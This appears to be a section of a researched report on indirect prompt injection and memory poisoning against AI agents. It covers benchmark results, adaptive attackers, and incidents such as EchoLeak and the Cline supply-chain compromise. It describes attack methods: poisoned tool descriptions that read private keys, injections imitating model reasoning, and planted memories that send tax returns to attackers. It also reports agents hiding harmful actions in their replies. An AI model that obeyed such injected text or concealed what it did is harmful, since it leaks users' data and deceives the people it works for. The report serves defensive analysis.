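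In a code repository, an attacker can plant instructions in comments, configuration files or the description of a proposed change. Developers put real instructions in the same places, so an injected one doesn't stand out. The consequences can also spread further. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' examples, a coding agent meant to fix a bug inserts a backdoor, which would reach everyone who installs the program.

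A tool's supplier can also hide instructions in the tool's description, which an agent using the Model Context Protocol receives to learn what the tool does and how to call it. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. In its demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool as an extra input, while the user saw what looked like a simple sum.

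A poisoned description can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. Invariant Labs used one to change how a model handled a trusted email tool, so that messages went to the attacker. A supplier can also offer a harmless description and change it after the user approves the tool. Software can prevent this by storing the approved description and rejecting any other version.

Designs that protect agents from hostile email may not stop attacks hidden in tool descriptions. CaMeL keeps emails away from the model that plans the agent's actions, but that model has to read the tool descriptions to plan. An accountant who installs a free calendar tool is therefore trusting its supplier much more than the sender of an email.

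### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Much of the public evidence about indirect injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. It designed a competition with the British government's AI Security Institute and several vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, and published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could plant text only in the data an agent read, so the results don't cover poisoned tool descriptions.

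Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its models did best. Participants saw the models under random names, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result.

For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The headline rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed this in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the figures were roughly 2% and 24%. An accounting firm would want to know about both concealed and disclosed failures, because client data has still leaked even if the assistant mentions it afterwards, although the firm can then warn its clients.

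A model with a low average can still have serious weak spots. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. They also kept succeeding against each model at a fairly steady rate, which suggests they weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended.

The most successful technique was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of nearly 14,000 cases. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer where text comes from partly by its style. Another participant used a template to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

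### An upper bound that wasn't

The participants had advantages most criminals would lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing an injection, and they knew exactly which command they needed to trigger. Gray Swan had also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

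That is true only for attackers with the participants' skill and patience. OpenAI later recreated the competition's scenarios and ran GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The competition also excluded attacks over several exchanges, in which the attacker can respond to what the agent does.

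### Attacks that travel between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. The first result comes from only 44 attacks, but across the other models, too, attacks usually transferred from strong models to weak ones and rarely from weak to strong.

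An attacker can therefore develop an injection against the most resistant model and expect it to work on many others, without knowing which one a victim uses. The vendors of weaker models would benefit most from seeing those attacks, but Gray Swan gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on open ones. It sent the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. OpenAI didn't receive the attacks on Opus 4.5, even though nearly half or more of them would probably have worked on its models. Customers would be safer if vendors pooled this data, though each vendor may prefer to keep its weaknesses from competitors.

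### What happens after a hundred attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time.

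| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is close for ten attempts and badly wrong for a hundred, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks could never succeed against 37% of targets and had a 7.5% chance per attempt against the rest. The average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%, but the attacker would succeed against 34% of targets within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly as measured.

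Three measurements can't prove that the remaining 37% are immune. If each attempt in those cases had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the result after a hundred attempts would look nearly the same as if they were immune, but a very persistent attacker would eventually get through.

The simple formula still holds when an attacker spreads the attempts across many targets. If the attacker sent one email to each of a hundred unrelated firms, the emails would reach easy and hard targets in their usual proportions, and the chance of at least one success would be about 99%. Because of that risk, the vendor whose product all these firms use has no reason to feel safe, even though a single firm that has withstood a hundred attacks has some.

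### The gains of 2026

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Less than a year later, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Anthropic's July system card compares it with the previous model, Opus 4.8, on four tests run with extended reasoning.

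| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | – |
| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a screen, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Web browsing, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.7% | 0% |

The benchmark in the first row replays 1,130 attacks that competitors had developed against other models. The coding and screen tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browsing test, attackers get ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

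With safeguards on, no browsing attack against Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* points out that this result depends on the safeguards. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. Even with safeguards, the test is too small to rule out a modest failure rate. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would have about a 5% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

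Other vendors' models did much worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

OpenAI's own test of indirect injection shows a large improvement since then. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's average failure rate as 3.77%. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. An attacker would therefore need about 18 times as many attempts for each success against Astra as against Sol.

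### Why these scores don't form one trend

Opus 4.5's 4.7% and Opus 5's 0.2%, the rate for a single attempt, come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that models became more than 20 times as robust in under a year. Even for Opus 4.5 alone, the rate varied with the test. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, 2.5% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on it, and 4.7% of the time on the earlier benchmark. The competition rate includes many clumsy attempts, while the other two come from attacks chosen because they were good.

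A benchmark can also change without being renamed. In July, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions by leaving on the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

When Gray Swan compares vendors, it tests Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but it tests other vendors' models through their public services, which may include such protections. This probably makes Claude's lead look smaller than it is. Another bias favours Claude. The benchmark contains attacks that contestants designed for particular models, and those models do worse on it as a result. Anthropic warned in July that this made Gemini 3.1 Pro's result unsuitable for comparison, and in September it stopped reporting results for models that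 recent competitions had targeted.

Even the effect of extended reasoning depends on the test. Reasoning cut Opus 4.8's failure rate on coding from 17.4% to 7.0%, but on web browsing the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). In September Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had accidentally left reasoning on in some earlier no-reasoning tests of newer Claude models, so some published comparisons of the two settings had reasoning on in both.

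Two scores show progress only if both models faced the same attacker under the same conditions. The rows of the July table nearly meet that standard, so they are better evidence than any longer series of scores.

### An attacker who has studied the defence

Even a fair comparison can mislead if the attacks are old. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

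The original tests mostly measured whether a defence stopped attacks written before it existed, but a real attacker can examine the defence before writing an attack. A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful as a test when vendors train on similar ones, because a model may learn to recognise those attacks without becoming harder to fool in general.

Anthropic cites this work as a reason to use adaptive attackers, but its own tests are only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the new one. According to Anthropic's September card, testers first developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7. If the July attacks were also developed against that model, the 3.7% for Opus 5 measures how well attacks on an older model carried over, and attackers who could study Opus 5 itself might do better.

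For September, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The coding results for Opus 5 show how much the outcome depends on the attacker.

| Coding test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios beaten at least once |
|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
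| September, stronger attacker, with probes scanning incoming text | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the evaluation. Real attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may alert the target. Both points apply to some extent to a private email assistant, but less to a popular coding agent, because a criminal can practise on their own copy first. The 90.9% figure greatly overstates everyday risk, but it shows that Opus 5 hadn't learned a general rule for ignoring injected instructions.

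### A safeguard that sent work to a weaker model

A change in the test setup can explain the rise from 0.56% to 2.68% in September without a better attacker. Opus 5 and the Fable models have a classifier that looks for requests for dangerous cybersecurity work and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without this rerouting in July and with it in September. In the September coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response. Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack, so the safeguard against dangerous cybersecurity work made hijacking more likely.

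The effect was greatest for Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts, and every success came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier had probably sent the most suspicious requests elsewhere. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, some attacks succeeded on requests the models answered themselves.

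The handover made no noticeable difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, so it may matter mainly for coding. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another. The problem could recur in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

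The robustness of the model that handles a customer's request matters more to that customer than the robustness of the newest model. An accountant who chooses an assistant for its excellent security score could have some of the work done by a model with a worse score.

### Are cheaper models easier to hijack?

Companies often give routine work, such as sorting email, to cheaper models. That work involves the most text from strangers, so a weakness in cheap models would matter a lot. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against the cheaper Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the cheapest. In the earlier competition, Claude Haiku 4.5 was likewise more vulnerable than Sonnet 4.5, which was more vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

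OpenAI's test puts its models in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Both results may differ because OpenAI trained all three models on attacks like those in its own test, and the smaller models learned to resist familiar attacks equally well but cope less well with unfamiliar ones. Neither set of results can confirm this. A company considering Luna to handle its email would still get a very different impression of its safety from each test.

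Among Anthropic's models, a cheaper model can be more robust than a more expensive one. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93% of browsing attempts, Opus 5 in 3.7%, and Mythos 5, the most capable of the three, in 29.7%. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to injection, which could easily have arisen by chance. They concluded that a vendor's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

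This is good news for buyers of cheap models, since vendors can make those models robust. It also means vendors can't rely on greater capability alone to make their models more secure.

### What better models change

The gains are the best evidence so far for releasing features and hardening them while people use them. Anthropic cut the success rate of the same coding attacks by more than 90% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while the product was already in use. But the stronger version of Shade arrived less than six weeks after the July results. Vendors who take this approach need to improve faster than attackers do, and a falling success rate for older attacks can't show whether they are.

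Supporters of withholding features can accept all of these gains without changing their position. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares making a model that is always helpful and harmless to making software that always is, and argues that decades of experience show this isn't enough to secure a system. It recommends that designers first decide what a realistic attacker could do and then design the system to withstand that attacker. Dziemian and colleagues, although their contest focused on models, also call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it. Meta intends its rule against combining three risky properties to last until models can reliably refuse injections. The September results suggest that any threshold for lifting that rule would have to specify the attacker as well as the success rate.

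A model's resistance to injected instructions affects which features are worth withholding. Suppose, with invented amounts, that an accounting firm's assistant receives 200 injected emails a year, each leak causes $100,000 of harm, and automatic replies are worth $25,000 a year to the firm. If 3.1% of the emails worked, as single attempts did against GPT-5.6 Sol, the firm could expect about six leaks and $620,000 of harm a year, so it should switch automatic replies off. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $20,000, and keeping automatic replies becomes reasonable. But if each leak exposed every client's tax records and caused $1 million of harm, the expected harm would be $200,000 even at the lower rate, and the firm should switch them off again.

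The differences between vendors somewhat strengthen the case for making them pay for the harm. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another vendor, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. If training methods explain much of that gap, many vendors could protect their users far better than they do, and Anderson argues that costs should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. A defender of the market could answer that Anthropic made its progress without any such liability, perhaps because large customers wanted more resistant models.

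That answer works only if the customers who choose the product also bear the losses. In the example of the $1 million leak, suppose the accounting firm would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Its expected loss from attacks would be $20,000 a year, which is less than automatic replies are worth to it, so it would leave the replies on. Its clients would bear the other $180,000 in expected losses each year.

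## Does memory make a single attack last?

The estimates so far count one loss for each successful injected email. Memory can raise the number of losses per email, because text an assistant saves from one email can affect what it does for weeks. In a 2026 test, an instruction planted by a single email still caused leaks after 100 harmless sessions. In another, the effect was much weaker when the assistant already had many genuine memories.

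### Saved facts, past chats and startup files

A model's parameters don't change when an assistant remembers something. Instead, the surrounding software stores text, in three main forms.

Saved facts are short notes, such as a user's preference for formal letters. The user can ask for a fact to be saved, or the model can save one during a conversation by calling a memory tool. In other systems, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and extracts the facts. Systems also differ in how they retrieve saved facts. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as placing every saved memory in the context window, while the open-source system Mem0 retrieves those closest in meaning to the user's request.

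An assistant can also draw on past chats. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it consisted only of saved facts, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares using it to talking to someone who "took a few notes". In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that curates memories from old chats. A more capable version, released in June 2026, uses many chats to build and update a picture of the user. For example, it can update a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that they went. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, for some users, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail.

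The third form is a set of files on the computer where the agent runs. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has text files for the user's profile, standing instructions, long-term memory and daily notes. The software loads some of them whenever the agent starts a task, and the agent can edit them.

The software usually retrieves a saved fact or an old chat only when it relates to the user's request, but an instruction in a file that loads every time is included whatever the user asks.

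### An attack with nothing suspicious on the day

Suppose a stranger emails the accounting firm, and hidden text in the message tells the assistant to remember that the firm's auditor gets a copy of all tax correspondence. When the accountant asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant writes it and also saves a note to memory that gives the attacker's address as the auditor's. This is the write stage, and it works best if the summary doesn't mention the note.

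The assistant works normally for weeks, and the accountant deletes the email. An ordinary request to send a client a draft tax return then triggers the attack. The software retrieves the note because it concerns tax, and the assistant sends a copy of the return to the attacker.

A stranger's text entered that last session only through the note, which looks like the accountant's own preference. A filter that scanned that day's mail would find nothing.

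Memory also creates a gap in Meta's rule against combining three risky properties in one session. The assistant can read untrusted text and change its memory in one session without opening any client records. In a later session, it opens client records and sends mail but reads nothing new from outsiders. Each session appears to have only two of the properties. The rule still works if the software counts stored memories as untrusted input, but then an assistant with memory can rarely handle private records and send mail without supervision.

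Tracing the cause is hard for the same reason. The log from the day of the leak contains a genuine request, a stored note and a sent email. An investigator has to connect the note to a message from weeks earlier, and the model may have reworded that message when saving it. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The firm could easily conclude that someone on its staff had set up the copying, and a client who wanted to sue would have trouble proving otherwise.

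### From laboratory attacks to marketing

Early research gave the attacker unusual access. AgentPoison inserted records directly into an agent's memory or document store. MINJA planted them by sending the agent ordinary queries, but a stranger who emails an accounting firm can't query its assistant. MINJA's developers reported that over 95% of their attempts to write a record succeeded and that, on most datasets, over 70% of attacks worked. But *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that they tested it largely under idealised conditions.

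In 2024 Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later got past Claude Code's automatic mode, showed that an outsider could plant memories in ChatGPT through content it read. OpenAI first closed his report as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then planted a memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked the route he used to send the data, but outsiders could still plant memories through content ChatGPT read.

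Businesses have since adopted the technique. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 memory-planting prompts in 60 days of links in email traffic. They came from 31 real companies, including a security vendor. The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, which opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Anyone could add such a button with freely available software.

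Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the recommendation. The effect varied between products, and some earlier attacks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. The method still matters because the planted instruction arrives as the user's own message, so training a model to distrust instructions in documents wouldn't stop it.

Researchers at Cisco found a more serious flaw in Claude Code and named it MemoryTrap. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the attack began with a routine developer workflow, then affected every project and session, even after a reboot, and made the agent give insecure coding advice. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) adds that one poisoned memory could spread to other users and to subagents, which do work the main agent delegates. Cisco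 says Anthropic responded by removing the capability involved from Claude Code's system prompt.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that plants a false memory in a personal agent using one email and no feedback from the victim. The researchers trained a model to write such emails by testing them on their own copy of an agent. They rewarded the model when the agent saved the false memory and its reply to the user gave no sign of this. In 56 new cases, the emails succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack counted as successful only if the memory also influenced the agent later.

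Many such agents check mail on a schedule while the user is away and contact the user only if something meets a set condition. Zhang and colleagues also tested this mode. An accountant whose agent works this way may not see any reply that could have accidentally revealed the new memory.

### How often a planted memory works

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages separately. They hid instructions in realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether each model saved a false memory. They then placed false memories among genuine ones, started new sessions and recorded what happened. These are the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related subject.

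| Model | Saved the memory | Software retrieved it | Agent acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed most in whether they saved the memory. Once it was saved, even the most resistant model acted on it more than half the time. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the software retrieved the memory only 13–18% of the time. Vendors therefore have their best chance of stopping the attack before the assistant saves the memory.

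Sonnet 4.6's low score here is hard to reconcile with the 71.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model, though the attacks and the software around the model were different. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this software matters a great deal, as GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when they gave it a memory setup like Claude's or Gemini's. They also tried, on the public chat websites, some attacks that had already worked in their tests. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The attacks therefore carry over to real products, but because they were chosen for having already worked, this result doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed.

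The 100-session result comes from *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, an attacker sends one email to a simulated assistant, which stores an instruction from it in memory. The instruction tells the assistant to wait until the user mentions finance, health, law, tax or identity, then send the user's message to the attacker. After 100 unrelated sessions, the attack worked up to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. An automated search had refined the emails against each memory system, so these rates are close to a worst case.

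For the accounting firm, the number of later tasks that one email affects matters as much as whether the attack works at all. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna by planting one instruction in an agent's first task and measuring its effect on later tasks. A basic attack affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Attacks refined for each system affected 9% to 46%. At a 21% rate, one email would lead to about ten bad outcomes if the assistant did 50 similar tasks after reading it.

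Those agents started with empty memories. The researchers also tried filling the memory with about 50 genuine conversations first and mixing tasks from several subjects. The planted instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, because the agents could retrieve genuine memories instead. In the system with the 5.3% rate, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

Letta, one of the five systems, keeps part of its memory permanently in the context window. In mixed-subject runs that started with an empty memory, the attack on Letta still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while its effect on the other four systems faded. When the memory was already full, the attack affected none of Letta's later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories kept the planted one out of the permanent part. A new customer's assistant may therefore be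 easier to poison than one with two years of notes.

### Dots and other agents that keep working

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, and follows up by email, text message or Slack. In its safety appendix on dots, OpenAI doesn't specify what a dot stores between tasks or for how long.

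OpenAI did test dots against large amounts of hostile email. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks got a dot to leak information, forward mail, divert a payment or take any other unauthorised action that the test counted. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email in response to what the dot did, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

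These are strong results, although 100 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3% per inbox. They also leave mostly open whether memory makes a single attack last. The second test used a fresh context for every attempt, so nothing from one hostile email could influence how the dot handled the next. The first test exposed a dot to many attacks in a row, but OpenAI reports only harmful actions, so a dot that saved a false bank account number to use next month would have passed.

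In another test, which had no attacker, a dot did one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same environment. Its permissions often changed without anyone saying so. Reviewers flagged violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten, but none was severe. Some involved carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, which is also how a planted fact would reach a task the attacker never saw. In a separate test where OpenAI changed permissions explicitly, dots adapted in all 17 cases.

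Human testers found some weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI tightened the rules and retested some of the scenarios. It was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch, but judged them hard to exploit because most attacks needed elaborate preparation, as well as either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

### What defences cost

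Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that users asked to approve each memory would miss most of the bad ones. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, and a background process that combines hundreds of chats may not produce separate facts to approve. Going back to saving only what users request would bring back the problem that OpenAI designed dreaming to solve. An easier improvement would be for ordinary software to notify the user of every saved fact, so that a hijacked model couldn't suppress the notice.

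Vendors can instead tell the model not to form memories from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with memories meant to change how an assistant talks or what it believes. A simple instruction barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of them. A version refined by automated search cut that to 1.2% and cut Kimi K2.6's rate from 95% to 6.2%. But when the attacker adapted to the new instruction, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. The instruction barely reduced the models' usefulness, since they all still saved memories when users asked directly.

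*MemPoison* (2026) found that checking each new memory works fairly well against a plainly false record, but much less well against records that become harmful only in combination or under a later trigger. For example, one email might give an address for the firm's auditor and another might mention that auditors receive copies of tax returns, and neither would look dangerous alone.

Labels that record where a memory came from could help with this. Software could let a fact from an email appear in a summary but never determine where money or documents are sent. CaMeL applies that principle within a single task, but for memory the label would have to stay with the fact for as long as the assistant remembers it. Keeping labels attached is easier with a list of separate facts than with a summary based on hundreds of chats. If one hostile email made the whole summary untrusted, the assistant would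 have to ask the user about nearly everything. Labels also wouldn't catch Microsoft's marketing links, whose instructions appear to come from the user.

Expiry dates limit how long an attack can last, but they also delete useful facts, including some that an accountant needs only once a year. The 100-session wait in Das and colleagues' test would take four weeks at five sessions per working day, so a memory that expired after a month would outlast it. An agent can also renew a planted memory by acting on it and recording what it did, which creates a copy of the planted content. In one of the systems Yang and colleagues tested with refined attacks, 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content included such a copy. Removing only the original would leave the copies in place.

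Deletion has the same problem in ordinary products. A ChatGPT user who wants to remove a fact completely may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, any copy in the memory summary, and the source in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. Microsoft suggests clearing an assistant's memory after clicking a questionable link, but the accounting firm could lose two years of notes that way because of one bad entry.

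Das and colleagues tested four defences against these attacks. In most cases the defences cut success rates to between 0% and 5%, and the strictest one stopped every attack. The loss of usefulness varied widely with the kind of work and was sometimes too great to accept. A firm that uses its assistant mainly to summarise mail could accept restrictions that would ruin an assistant meant to follow up on what clients wrote last month.

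### The missing figure

OpenAI's appendix on dots gives no rate for attacks that plant a memory in one session and use it in another. The Anthropic results compared earlier cover coding, browsing, operating a screen and other tools. The best figures for memory come from outside researchers, who often have to build their own version of a product. Some of Yang's colleagues work at Microsoft, but the team tested open-source memory systems, not Copilot.

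A buyer can't tell from an ordinary injection score, which covers only the first session, whether memory makes a product much riskier. With refined attacks on the memory system Graphiti, the agent carried out the planted instruction in the first session only 4.3% of the time, but did so at least once later in 30.1% of runs. With the basic attack on Letta, the rate was higher in the first session (24.2%) than later (16.7%).

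Vendors could publish how often their products save a planted memory, retrieve it and act on it, after different numbers of sessions and with both new and well-used accounts. Outsiders can't easily measure the retrieval step, because they can't see everything a commercial assistant retrieves. Without those figures, the accounting firm's most cautious choice is to switch memory off for any assistant that reads strangers' email and can also send mail. The firm would then have to explain each client's circumstances again in every session.

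## Who has paid for successful attacks so far?

The accounting firm loses time every day by switching memory off, even if nobody ever attacks it. Researchers have hijacked many kinds of AI agent in tests, but few real attacks are publicly known to have cost anyone money.

In the largest case, thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, using one of the exchange's own AI tools. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. No model developer is known to have paid a victim in any of the four cases below.

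### A severe flaw with no known victims

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email and documents. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, it retrieves that email along with internal files. The model then writes confidential data into the web address of an image, and loading the image sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

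EchoLeak exploited Copilot's ability to search private files alongside email from strangers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. So Microsoft paid for the repair, and Aim, which found the flaw, paid for the research. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone else found it before Aim did, because a theft would have looked like an employee asking a question and a picture loading.

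### Web pages that charge agents three dollars

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes attacks written by criminals rather than researchers, but it isn't clear that any agent fell for them. One website posed as documentation for Python software and used search engine tricks to rank highly. Off-screen text told any AI agent working on a coding problem that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, then generated a fake key. It made the same offer to human visitors.

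The feature at risk was tool use, specifically browsing and paying. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had both abilities and no spending limit, but no real money. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results show only what an agent would do in a sandbox, though Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but all were larger than the page requested, so they probably came from earlier scams.

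Even so, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists financial losses among the results. Totals based on such databases may include unconfirmed losses.

The scam could also have had victims who never noticed. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If 20,000 agents each paid $3, the criminals would collect $60,000, and few users would bother to report a missing $3.

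### The hijacked assistant at Cline

The attack on Cline in February 2026 reached real users. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports on its GitHub page, where anyone could file one. As *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* explains, a configuration mistake gave the sorting process access to credentials for Cline's code repository, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal them.

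Khan got no response to the reports he sent Cline, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), and published the flaw on February 9. In a later update, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he stressed that he had tested it only on a copy of the repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it.

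The attacker put the injection in the title of a problem report, obtained the token needed to publish Cline's software, and released a version that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. That may not mean 4,000 machines, since automated systems also download packages and some people install them more than once.

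Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) emphasises that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the attacker changed nothing else in the package. Cline rated the incident low severity, which is generous for software that gave an unrequested AI agent full access to developers' computers. The rating also looks odd next to the severity score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, which had no known victims.

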